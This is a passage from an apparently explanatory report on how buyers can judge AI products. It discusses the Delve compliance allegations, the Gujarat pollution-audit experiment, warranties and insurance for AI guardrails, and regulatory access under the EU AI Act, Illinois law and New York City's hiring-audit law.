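Delve denies wrongdoing. According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the company says that it doesn't issue reports, independent auditors are responsible for the opinions, and customers can choose their own auditor. It describes the pre-filled material as standard templates. A timeline from Infinity Compliance adds that Delve compared itself to tax preparation software and said in April that it had found evidence of a breach by someone posing as a customer. Such a breach might explain how information got out, but it wouldn't affect whether the audits were sound.

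Delve's chief operating officer has since confirmed that the company "parted ways" with Y Combinator, the startup investor that had backed it, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Embattled startup Delve has 'parted ways' with Y Combinator*. Inc. reports that customers including Lovable and Wispr Flow announced moves to rival platforms. Investors and customers may leave to protect their own reputations, so these departures don't prove the allegations. Chio wrote in late May 2026 that the allegations remained unproven.

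### What a customer could have noticed

DeepDelver's account is one-sided, but most of what it describes would have been visible to a customer without any leak:

- The price fell from $15,000 to $6,000 once the customer mentioned a competitor. The lower price included a second certification and 200 hours of penetration testing, in which experts try to break into a company's systems. Even if everything else were free, that would be $30 an hour.
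- The customer had 24 hours to accept.
- A public web page listed the customer's security measures as complete before it had done any work.
- Forms arrived already filled in, including minutes of board meetings that had not taken place.
- Delve said that none of its customers had ever failed an audit.
- Employees who had done no security training appeared in the records as having completed it.
- When customers asked hard questions, Delve proposed a phone call.

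DeepDelver's company noticed several of these signs but carried on because it wanted the report quickly to win contracts. It also passed on answers about its security that it knew were false. A vendor with a weak certificate often has no reason to complain, so the vendor's customer has to look for the problem.

The hospital would see only the finished report, but it could still find clues. DeepDelver says every Type II report listed cyber insurance as a control and then gave a conclusion about security incidents, a mismatch that a careful reader would notice. IANS recommends that companies pick five to ten of their own controls at random and check that current evidence exists. The hospital can ask the vendor to do this while it watches. It can also ask how many clients the auditor has, how many people do the work, and whether the auditor gets business from the vendor's compliance platform.

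### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on audits paid for by the company being audited comes from factories. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required industrial plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor each year. The auditor visits three times, measures the plant's pollution and reports to the state regulator.

Plants and auditors told Duflo and colleagues that a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, then about $200 to $300. That was less than it cost to take the measurements, so some auditors had probably not taken them, even though the rules looked strict. Auditors had to requalify every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports.

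Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly assigned about half (233, by 3ie's count) to a new system and left the rest as they were.

| | Ordinary system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | Random assignment |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central pool, at a flat rate that covered the work and a modest profit |
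| Checks on the auditor | Very few | A 20% chance that a technical agency would repeat the measurements without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, pay depended on how well the auditor's readings matched the repeats |
| False reports that a reading met the standard | 29% | About 6% |

The agencies took the repeat measurements, called back-checks, at the same spots as the auditor, usually within a couple of weeks. Near the end of the study, they also back-checked a random sample of plants in the ordinary system, which let Duflo and colleagues measure false reports there. Many of the false readings were just under the legal limit, where they would pass without looking suspiciously good.

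In the ordinary system, auditors' readings averaged 0.30 standard deviations below the back-checks (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The new system raised reported readings by 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations relative to the back-checks, closing between half and 70% of that gap. Some auditors worked under both systems at once. The result held when Duflo and colleagues compared each of these auditors' readings under the two systems, which means the same people reported more honestly at the plants that had not hired them.

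Plants in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in a separate survey about six months after the last audits. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. They also risked the harshest penalties, which the regulator reserved for plants far above the limit.

Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed. They have weaker, non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments helped. It would be a mistake to credit random assignment or pooled fees alone, since an auditor with a guaranteed fee and no back-checks could collect the fee without doing the work.

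### How far the result carries over to AI

The experiment depended on a second agency being able to repeat the measurement. A guardrail's miss rate is even easier to remeasure than pollution. Smoke changes from day to day, but a second tester can run the same version of the guardrail on the same sealed cases and should get nearly the same number. Even a few back-checks would deter cheating. If each report has a 20% chance of a back-check, an auditor who falsifies five reports has a 67% chance of facing at least one back-check.

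Back-checking suits red-teaming less well. Two competent teams can find different flaws, so a new finding by the second team doesn't show that the first was careless. Back-checking could still confirm that the first team worked the hours it reported and that its attacks worked as described. For a management certificate, a second auditor could recheck the records, but confirming their accuracy would provide little evidence about the product.

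Gujarat also had a legal limit on pollution and a regulator that could close a plant or cut off its water and electricity. Duflo and colleagues presume that plants cut emissions because they expected the regulator to receive more reliable reports. However, no authority sets a maximum miss rate for guardrails. A hospital can refuse to buy a guardrail that performs poorly, but only if it sees the honest report. More truthful audits of AI products might therefore help careful buyers without making many vendors improve.

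An AI vendor might also worry that an auditor would steal its business, which a factory usually wouldn't fear from a pollution auditor. Gujarat had hundreds of plants to share among auditors, but only a few companies build the most capable AI models, so assigning their auditors at random would soon repeat the same pairings. Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors. In AI, the best candidates for this approach are simple products with many vendors and an error rate that testers can measure, such as guardrails and detectors.

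### Reforms, and the case against each

A regulator or industry body could assign auditors from an approved list, which would stop vendors from shopping for a lenient one. But AI auditors have different skills, and a firm that is good at checking access records may have nobody who can attack a chatbot in Spanish. The vendor would also have to show its secrets to a firm it didn't choose, perhaps one that works for a rival. The body could match auditors by skill and let a vendor reject one for a stated conflict of interest, as long as vendors couldn't keep rejecting auditors until they got the one they wanted. Because auditors would no longer win clients by doing better work, somebody would also have to check their work and drop the bad auditors.

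Pooled fees remove an auditor's reason to please the vendor, because each vendor pays into a fund and the fund pays the auditor. The fee is hard to set. If it is too low, auditors skimp, and if it is too high, small vendors may be unable to afford it. A flat fee also works better when audits involve similar work, such as three visits to a factory, than when they range from a single classifier to an agent with access to a bank's payment system. The worst vendors could stay out of a voluntary scheme, so a pool that covered them would probably need the backing of a law or a group of large buyers.

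American accounting firms that perform SOC 2 audits must have another accounting firm review that work, usually about every three years. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Rubbinaccio (2026) found that 193 of 261 SOC 2 audit firms had a current, public pass with no deficiencies. Of the rest, 31 hid their results (which the rules allow), 17 had old or overdue reviews, 9 had never been reviewed, 7 had passed with deficiencies, and 4 had failed. Rubbinaccio works for a compliance platform that competes with Delve, but buyers can look up a firm in the same public records.

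A peer reviewer who reads one file can't tell whether an audit firm writes the same file for every client. In May 2026, the AICPA advised reviewers who see signs of elevated risk to compare several of the firm's SOC 2 engagements, often about five. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) says that engagements with identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests don't meet professional standards if the firm hasn't tailored the work to each client's risks. The article doesn't mention Delve.

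The main objection is that reviewers have the same conflict of interest as auditors, because audit firms generally choose and pay them. The AICPA has experts recheck some reviews, but those experts may need checking too. Back-checks partly avoid this problem because the agency measures the pollution again instead of relying on the auditor's paperwork.

Professional standards work by giving individuals something to lose. The accountants' code forbids misleading advertising, such as guaranteeing a clean audit, and an accountant can't get around the rule by having a software company make the promise. A firm that breaks professional standards can also face a complaint to its state licensing board. AI auditing has no comparable licence, so someone dismissed for careless work can set up again under another name. In its 2025 roadmap, the UK government planned to start with a voluntary code of ethics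 and a list of skills, and work towards professional certification. An argument against relying on these measures is that accountants already had a code, licences and peer review when the market for fast SOC 2 reports grew.

A standards board would write the rules for audits, such as the smallest acceptable test, how to report exclusions, and when a finding expires. David Manheim and colleagues proposed such a board for AI in 2024, arguing that any fixed standard would soon be out of date. A board could stop auditors from competing to offer the narrowest scope, since they would all have to meet the same minimum. However, large vendors and audit firms can spare the staff to sit on the board and may write rules that suit them. A board that acts before experts agree on good methods could also make a poor test compulsory.

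None of these bodies changes who pays for the audit. After the American accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress created a board that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. Three former heads of the securities regulator also wanted to require companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't adopt the idea. Companies still pay their own auditors. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives.

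### The case for letting vendors pay

Supporters of the auditee-pays model can reply that a young audit market wouldn't exist without it. If one hospital spends $50,000 on an audit of a guardrail, other hospitals can use the result for free, so each has a reason to wait for another to go first. The vendor gains from every sale the audit brings, so it is the one party willing to pay, and it also controls access to the product. Auditors need paid work to train staff and develop better tests, and strict rules introduced now might leave buyers with no audits.

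BBBOnLine's seal suggests that a certifier can take money from the companies it certifies and still provide some information if its requirements are strict enough. This is a good argument for letting vendors pay for audits, but a weaker one for letting them control the rest of the process. A group of hospitals could name three acceptable auditors, let the vendor hire one, and have a second firm repeat one test in five. The vendor could pay the whole fee before the audit starts, so it couldn't withhold money over a bad result. The auditor could disclose what share of its income comes from the vendor and from any platform that referred the vendor.

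These steps would raise the price of an audit, and some small vendors would go without one. That may be better for buyers than a cheap certificate that attracts the vendors least able to pass a trial. The argument for leaving vendors in control is also much weaker once a law or a large buyer makes the audit compulsory, because vendors then have to get one no matter who chooses the auditor.

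## Warranties and insurance as evidence of quality

Under a warranty, a vendor pays customers when its product fails, so vendors whose products fail more often pay more. An audit costs a vendor about the same whether or not its guardrail works. Woods and Moore draw this contrast for security software in *Cyber warranties* (2020). A warranty therefore gives buyers some evidence of quality without their having to inspect the product, as long as it is expensive enough to deter vendors who expect their products to fail.

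### When a warranty separates good vendors from bad

Suppose the careful guardrail in the earlier lemons example has a 5% chance of a serious failure each year and the careless one has a 50% chance. Buyers can't tell them apart, but they will pay $100,000, the careful guardrail's value, for a guardrail with a warranty and $20,000, the careless one's value, for a guardrail without a warranty. The warranty pays $200,000 if the guardrail has a serious failure during the year.

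| | Careful vendor | Careless vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Price with the warranty | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Cost of the product | $70,000 | $10,000 |
| Average payout | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Profit with the warranty | $20,000 | –$10,000 |
| Profit without it | None, so it leaves the market | $10,000 |

Only the careful vendor offers the warranty, so buyers are right to trust the warranty. This result depends on the size of the payout. If the warranty only refunded the $100,000 price, the careless vendor would offer it and earn $40,000. If it paid $700,000, even the careful vendor would lose money by offering it.

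Let *W* be the payout, *P* the price with a warranty, *p* the price without one, *c* the careful vendor's cost, and *g* and *b* the chances that the good and bad products fail. The warranty separates the two vendors when

(*P* − *p*)/*b* < *W* < (*P* − *c*)/*g*

In this example, any payout between $160,000 and $600,000 would distinguish the careless guardrail from the better one. If the careless guardrail failed in only 10% of years and nothing else changed, the lower limit would be $800,000, which is above the upper limit, so no payout would distinguish the two. A warranty is therefore better at exposing very bad products than mediocre ones.

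### How the small print removes the signal

Any term that lets the vendor avoid paying for some failures has the same effect as a smaller payout. If the hospital could collect on only one failure in five, the $200,000 warranty would cost the careless vendor $20,000 a year on average. The vendor would then earn $70,000 by offering the warranty, so the warranty would no longer be evidence of quality.

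Woods and Moore examined 15 warranties on security products. Ten covered only repair or replacement of the product. The other five covered some consequences of an attack, with limits from $10,000 to $5 million, but none covered regulatory fines or claims by third parties. A hospital with a similar warranty on its AI guardrail could not use it to recover compensation paid to a patient.

The first column below gives terms from the study. The second gives invented equivalents for the hospital's guardrail.

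| Term in a security warranty | Equivalent for the guardrail |
|---|---|
| A code reviewer pays only for attacks through publicly known flaws | The vendor pays only for jailbreaks that someone had already published |
| A monitoring firm pays only for attacks by advanced, persistent attackers | The vendor doesn't pay if an ordinary patient gets overdose advice |
| A back-up firm doesn't pay if weak or stolen passwords led to the breach | The vendor doesn't pay if the hospital had changed a setting |
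| The customer must maintain the product properly, with no definition of "properly" | The hospital must use the guardrail "responsibly" |

Some exclusions are reasonable, since nobody can review code for flaws that are still unknown. Woods and Moore found the monitoring firm's exclusion strange, because ordinary attacks should be easier to detect than advanced ones. They concluded that the warranties transferred little risk but made vendors admit what their products could not do. The hospital can use the list of exclusions to learn a product's limits, even if it does not expect to collect any money.

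Liability caps also weaken the signal. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the think tank CSIS, quotes OpenAI's standard business terms, which limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A guardrail vendor with the same cap would offer at most a refund, which the careless vendor in the example could afford.

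Customers may also struggle to prove what caused a loss. Woods (2023) notes in *Lemons and Liability* that investigators of security failures often can't identify a single cause, and that the legal system gives companies reasons to obscure it. The hospital might have to prove that its guardrail was set up correctly, that the guardrail let through a dangerous answer, and that the answer led a patient to take an overdose. The vendor could dispute each point.

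There is some evidence that warranties signal quality. Woods compared 13,600 customer ratings of 31 products that protect computers from attack. The five products with a warranty averaged 4.81 stars, against 4.46 for the rest. The difference is statistically significant, but only five vendors offered warranties, and they may differ from the others in many other ways. The ratings also reflect things like customer service, and customers can't easily see how many attacks a product missed.

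Warranties also tend to disappear. According to Coalition's *The Unrealized Vision of Cyber Warranties*, four of the six cyber warranties announced before 2020 had apparently gone by 2024. About 6.6% of large businesses made a cyber insurance claim in 2023. At that rate, a business would make one claim every 15 years on average, and many customers would have lost their warranty before they needed it. CrowdStrike, a large security company, said in 2022 that it had paid no claims in the four years since introducing its warranty. Coalition takes this as proof that such warranties are largely marketing, but a very good product would also produce no claims. Coalition sells cyber insurance and employed Woods, so it has an interest in making warranties look bad.

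### A trigger that the buyer can measure

The hospital can avoid most disputes about causes by tying the payout to an error rate, so that nobody has to show that a patient was harmed. Suppose an independent tester runs 300 new dangerous answers through the live guardrail each year, and the vendor pays $200,000 if the guardrail misses 25 or more. A guardrail with a true miss rate of 5% would have about a 1% chance of triggering the payout, while one with a true miss rate of 12% would have about a 98% chance.

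The hospital and the vendor should agree on who runs the test, because the hospital would gain money if the cases were unfairly hard and the vendor would save money if they were easy. The hospital should also set the warranty's length in the contract so that the vendor can't withdraw it after the sale.

The vendor must also be able to pay. If it has promised $200,000 to each of 500 hospitals and an update breaks the guardrail everywhere, it will owe $100 million. A small company would go bankrupt, and a careless one might have planned from the start to do that rather than pay. Insurers backed some of the warranties that Woods and Moore studied. This makes payment more likely and means that someone other than the vendor has had to judge the product.

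### How an insurer judges a product it cannot open

An insurer can cover a guardrail without knowing how it works if the insurer can estimate how often the guardrail will fail and how much each failure will cost. To make those estimates, it can ask the vendor questions, run tests, and study past performance. It can also exclude failures it can't estimate and charge more for what remains uncertain.

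The cheapest way for insurers to assess a client is to ask questions. CSIS reports that underwriters at the insurer Beazley, who decide whom to insure and at what price, ask about AI governance before they offer cover. But in a 2025 survey of 144 people in the Lloyd's of London insurance market, the Lloyd's Market Association found that insurers collected little data on how their clients used AI.

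Munich Re, a German company that mainly insures other insurers, has sold cover for AI performance since 2018. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the company first examines how the client built the model, looking for problems such as unrepresentative training data or poor monitoring. It then uses the model's past performance to estimate how likely the model is to fall short. Better and more stable models get lower premiums. According to CSIS, the insurer and client agree on a target accuracy or error rate, and the policy pays when the model does worse. The hospital's own warranty could use the same kind of trigger.

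In another example, Munich Re reviews a bank's model for valuing houses and pays for mistakes that a human valuer would not have made. This trigger is harder to apply because the bank and the insurer could disagree about whether a human would have made the same mistake.

Munich Re also says that vendors can use its insurance to guarantee that a fraud detector will catch every fraud. The guarantee means only that Munich Re will pay for the frauds the detector misses. A vendor could insure a fairly bad detector if it paid a high enough premium. Munich Re also asks why customers would need lengthy trials when the outcome is insured. A hospital would still need a lengthy trial, because a payment after an overdose doesn't undo the harm, and the insurer's performance data may come from other kinds of customers.

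Armilla, a specialist AI insurance company, covers hallucinations, inaccuracies and underperformance for up to $25 million per client. It also sells performance warranties for vendors. *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market* (Wahl, 2026), written for Armilla, argues that insurance should reward clients who get independent assurance, but accepts that methods for measuring AI risk are still maturing. Armilla is a managing general agent, a firm that arranges and underwrites policies for other insurers, and its backers include Chaucer and Axis Capital. Such agents usually earn commission, so they may have less to lose from a bad judgment than the insurers behind them.

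AIUC, which insures the AI agents it certifies, offers up to $50 million in coverage per client. Fortune (2025) reported that its prices depend on how safe a system proves in testing. One client is ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents. Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance* says that certification involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures. ElevenLabs says the results enabled "leading insurers" to offer it a policy. A buyer would still need to know how many of those tests the agents failed.

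All three companies profit if buyers believe insured AI products are better, and they publish far more about what they cover than about what they exclude. The hospital should ask the vendor for the policy itself, the premium, and the version number of the product the insurer examined.

The premium can be especially informative. If an insurer charges $12,000 for a policy that pays a fixed $200,000 after a failure, it probably expects to pay out less than 6% of the time, because it must also cover its expenses. If it charges a rival vendor $60,000 for the same payout, it presumably thinks the rival's product is much more likely to fail. Such comparisons work only if the policies have the same exclusions. A new insurer may also undercharge at first to win customers.

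### What cyber insurance teaches

Cyber insurers have spent more than two decades judging security they can't fully see. *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal paper written in the hope that AI insurers will act as private regulators, cites the researcher Josephine Wolff's finding that cyber insurers assess specific technical controls and factor them into their prices. It also cites evidence that they have struggled to work out which controls reduce risk most, even as their questionnaires became more detailed. These findings are compatible because an insurer can charge less for a control without knowing whether it works.

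An insurer needs a lot of data to find out whether a control reduces claims. If 6.6% of clients make a claim each year, it would need about 670 clients with the control and 670 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting that the control halves claims. To detect a fall from 6.6% to 5%, it would need about 3,300 of each. Even then, companies that adopt one control may be more careful in other ways, so the insurer could overestimate the control's effect.

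Clients may also answer an insurer's questions wrongly. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a policy held by International Control Services, an American electronics manufacturer. The company had said it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. After a ransomware attack, Travelers alleged that the company used it only to protect its firewall, and the two sides agreed to cancel the policy. An insurer that can cancel a policy over false answers has less reason to check them before selling it. If a guardrail vendor gives its insurer false answers, there may be no money to pay a hospital's claim under the warranty. The hospital should therefore ask whether the insurer would still pay it if the vendor's answers were false.

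CSIS summarises a 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Wolff, who concluded that cyber insurance had largely failed as a regulator. Insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, set shallow requirements, and enforced them inconsistently. They also routinely reimbursed ransoms, which may have helped finance the attackers. CSIS attributes the failure partly to a lack of shared incident data, auditable standards, and tools for verifying clients' security. Cyber insurance still became a large business, so commercial success doesn't show that insurers can tell good security from bad.

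### AI exclusions and cover in 2026

Most business insurance policies predate generative AI and don't mention it. Insurers call this "silent" cover, because the policy neither explicitly includes nor excludes AI losses. More than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may be in such conventional policies, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report led by AIUC and cited by Rosanes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. AIUC sells an alternative, so it benefits if clients worry about silent cover.

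Insurers have begun to exclude AI explicitly. In January 2026 the organisation that drafts standard American policy wording introduced an optional exclusion for general liability insurance. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that the exclusion removes cover for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI, which it defines broadly enough to include systems that produce text, images or code. The exclusion could apply if the hospital's chatbot gave a patient overdose advice, even if the hospital had a good guardrail.

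W.R. Berkley, another insurer, has sought approval for wording that excludes claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, as the law firm Ropes & Gray reports. A company might then lose its cover just because a claimant alleges that it used AI. CSIS says that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026 and that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. An insurer may not use an exclusion after getting it approved. AIG, for example, obtained one but said it had no current plans to apply it.

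In September, Rosanes (2026), in *Most carriers are silent on AI*, described insurers as split on how to treat AI. Some were adding cover, such as CFC, which had explicitly included AI in seven of its product lines in June. Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, reports that the head of Marsh, a broker that earns money by arranging cover, warned in October that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" and said there had been very few claims so far. The law firm Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* adds that insurers are narrowing each kind of policy separately, so a loss could end up covered by none of them.

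The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey are more optimistic. CSIS quotes their prediction that fears about insuring AI "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted", because existing policies already pay some AI claims.

The hospital can learn about a guardrail's quality only from an insurer that examined the product and set a price for it. Blanket exclusions apply to good and bad products alike, and an insurer that provides silent cover may never have considered the product. The hospital should separately ask its insurer to confirm in writing whether its policy covers the chatbot. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle insurers' requests for exclusions quickly and to require explicit cover for AI risks when they buy from leading AI developers.

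### Requiring insurance instead of letting developers choose auditors

Several proposals would have governments license private organisations to check AI developers' safety. The Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would usually choose and pay these organisations, and recommends mandatory liability insurance instead. A lenient auditor keeps its fee even if the developer later causes a disaster. An insurer would have to pay for the damage, so it has a reason to look closely and to charge careless developers more.

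An insurer may care more about safety than its clients do. The Institute for Law and AI compares such an insurer to a fire insurer that covers a whole neighbourhood. A homeowner who makes one house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours but gets nothing for protecting them, while the insurer saves money on every house. An insurer that covers several AI developers could similarly pay for research that helps them all.

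An insurer could choose and pay an auditor, then use the findings to set the premium. CSIS favours licensed auditors partly because insurers need someone to verify what clients tell them. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes such licensing, sponsored the CSIS research.

Insurers care only about the losses they would have to pay for, which may be a small fraction of the harm when a loss is rare but very large. Suppose a developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but an insurer whose policy is limited to $300 million expects to pay only $300,000 a year. An inspection that halved the risk would prevent an average of $50 million of harm a year but save the insurer just $150,000, so the insurer would have little reason to pay for a thorough one.

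CSIS cites a report that OpenAI had obtained about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, so a limit of that size is realistic. By comparison, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the capacity of insurers. Performance insurance is not designed for such incidents, as Munich Re says its cover suits "high frequency, low severity events".

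*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that leading developers insure one another through a non-profit company that they own. They would know more about the technology than an ordinary insurer, but they are rivals with secrets to protect, and they might agree to go easy on one another. The paper also suggests catastrophe bonds. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* explains that investors in these bonds receive regular payments from the developer but lose some or all of their money if a defined disaster occurs. The bonds would bring in more capital, though *Underwriting the Agent Economy* says they can't replace safety standards and audits.

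Trout (2024) proposes a government insurance programme that developers would have to join if they trained models using more than a certain amount of computing power. Part of the programme would support safety research. Developers would pay a fee for each training run, which Trout recommends basing on computing power. Computing power is easier to measure than how careful a developer is, but unless the fee also reflected safety measures, a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one for a training run of the same size.

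Insurers have little data for pricing AI risk. If an insurer covers 100 guardrails for a year and receives no claims, the true claim rate could still be as high as about 3%, so the fair premium for $200,000 of cover could be anywhere from almost nothing to $6,000. Sellers (2026) reports in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* that a study of 713 AI incidents and 249 lawsuits contained few cases against companies that merely use AI. The Casualty Actuarial Society, a body for insurance statisticians, says AI agents' risk is hard to price because they behave unpredictably and leave sparse records of what they did.

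Insurers can measure the error rates of guardrails and detectors directly, without waiting for claims, but they still need to know how often an error causes a loss and how large that loss is. Schwarcz and Wolff want regulators to require companies to report AI incidents in a standard form, and the AIUC-led report recommends a voluntary, anonymous database. Neither would give insurers useful data on kinds of disasters that have never happened.

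A developer that must buy insurance will want the cheapest policy that satisfies the law. An insurer that demands the model's weights and a month of testing may lose the sale to one that asks only ten questions. Cyber insurers competed by asking less of applicants, even though the law did not require anyone to buy their policies. A lenient insurer should eventually lose money, but if large losses are rare, it may collect premiums for many years first. The managers who set the prices may have left by then.

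A law could require every insurer to run the same minimum tests, using auditors the developer didn't choose. It would also need to set a minimum payout and forbid exclusions for the harms the insurance is meant to cover. Otherwise a developer could comply by buying a policy that would never pay for those harms.

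## What regulators can compel a vendor to show

Unlike insurers, regulators don't compete for customers, so they can ask hard questions without losing business. If a company refuses to hand over documents, data or code, they can fine it or take its product off the market. The law also usually requires them to keep what they see confidential, which answers much of a vendor's objection to showing it.

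### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 requires developers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to document how they designed, trained and tested each system. National market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale, can demand that documentation. According to the law firm CMS, the authorities can also get the data sets used for training and testing and, under certain conditions, the source code.

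Another law firm, Mishcon de Reya, reproduces the conditions for access to source code. The authority must need the code to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements. It must also have exhausted the tests and checks it can do with the developer's data and documents, or found them insufficient. This provision mentions code but not weights. A trained guardrail's verdicts depend mostly on its weights, so reading its code would be less informative than reading the code of ordinary software.

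The Act's confidentiality rules protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, and must secure it and delete it when they no longer need it.

Few guardrails are high-risk systems themselves, so the Act affects them mainly through the systems they protect. A company that supplies a component for a high-risk system must agree in writing to give that system's developer the information and technical access the developer needs to comply. The developer could use this agreement to get a guardrail vendor's test records.

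In July 2026 the EU delayed many of these duties. Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* gives the new dates for high-risk systems.

| Part of the Act | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Duties on stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools | Start on 2 December 2027 |
| Duties on high-risk AI that is a safety component of a regulated product | Start on 2 August 2028 |
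| Authorities' power to demand data and source code | In force since August 2026, but with little to enforce yet |
| Rules for outside assessors of high-risk systems | In force since August 2025 |
| Duties on developers of general-purpose models | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |

The delay covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The power to demand source code is in a different chapter, so it wasn't delayed. But it will be of little use until December 2027, because authorities can use it only to check requirements that don't yet apply.

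The rules for assessors were not delayed either. They apply to "notified bodies", organisations that governments designate to assess some high-risk systems before sale. A notified body must be competent, independent of the developer and able to keep secrets. The rules don't apply to private red teams or issuers of voluntary certificates, and the developers of most stand-alone high-risk systems may assess their own compliance.

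General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, are covered by separate rules. Their developers must keep technical documentation and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. If the documents aren't enough, or if a model may pose a risk on a large scale, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model for the evaluation, including its source code. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the July amendments expanded the AI Office's enforcement role.

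When a product relies on another company's model, a national authority may be unable to get information about that model. Under the Act's original wording, which myctrl.tools' *Article 75.3* summarises, the authority may then ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant.

Private buyers see little of this material. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content and tell companies that build on their models what the models can and can't do. A hospital that builds its own chatbot on such a model is entitled to information about its capabilities and limits, but one that buys a finished chatbot would have to ask its vendor for it.

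### Illinois and the federal government

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of leading AI developers, but the law doesn't cover guardrail vendors. Its main requirements apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that develop models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the law firm Cooley (2026).

From January 2028, each of these developers must hire an auditor every year. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says the auditor checks whether the developer meets the law's requirements for a safety framework, a document that explains how the developer manages catastrophic risks. The developer writes its own framework, so it can make compliance easier by promising less.

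The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a software reseller. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The law gives private buyers no right to sue.

Outsiders will get a summary of each audit and a redacted report within 30 days. They will also get a report whenever a developer releases a new or substantially changed frontier model. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says this report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and how far outside evaluators were involved. A hospital could learn from these documents whether a developer followed its own procedures, but probably not how often the developer's model recommends an overdose.

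Federal access to new models is nominally voluntary. A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes how the government used export controls that month to make Anthropic withdraw two models, which returned in July. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders can't tell what the government tests or what results would concern officials, so a model's release doesn't prove that it passed.

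### New York City's hiring audits

Illinois's audits and the EU's high-risk duties haven't started, so the best evidence on compulsory AI audits comes from New York City's Local Law 144. Employers that use certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote must get an independent bias audit at least once a year, publish a summary and tell candidates about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since July 2023.

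The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each race and sex, and a ratio of at least 0.8 passes the four-fifths rule. The city doesn't require any particular ratio, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the tool.

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found published audit reports from only 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The others may not have been breaking the law, because employers have a lot of freedom to decide whether their tools fall under it, and outsiders can't see how the tools are used.

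Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published by early November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports, covering only about 2% of the Fortune 500. Of the 25 reports from 2023, they found 2024 follow-ups for only 13. Some employers or auditors had posted a new audit at the old one's web address, so the earlier results disappeared.

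Many of the published audits revealed little about the employer's own hiring. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. If there isn't enough real data, auditors may use test data instead, as they did in 16% of the reports. In some of these, the auditor had a computer generate random scores for imaginary applicants, so the results don't show how the tool treats real ones.

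Missing data was a more common problem. In 83% of audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and auditors left those applicants out of the ratios. Suppose a tool selects 50% of men and 45 of 100 women, which gives a ratio of 0.9. Another 30 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 30 were women and the tool rejected them, its selection rate for women would be 45 out of 130, and the ratio would fall to 0.69. If the tool selected all 30 women, the ratio would rise to 1.15.

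Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that gave enough information. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that the missing applicants probably don't all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

The city did little to enforce the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. The comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), while the city's department had found one.

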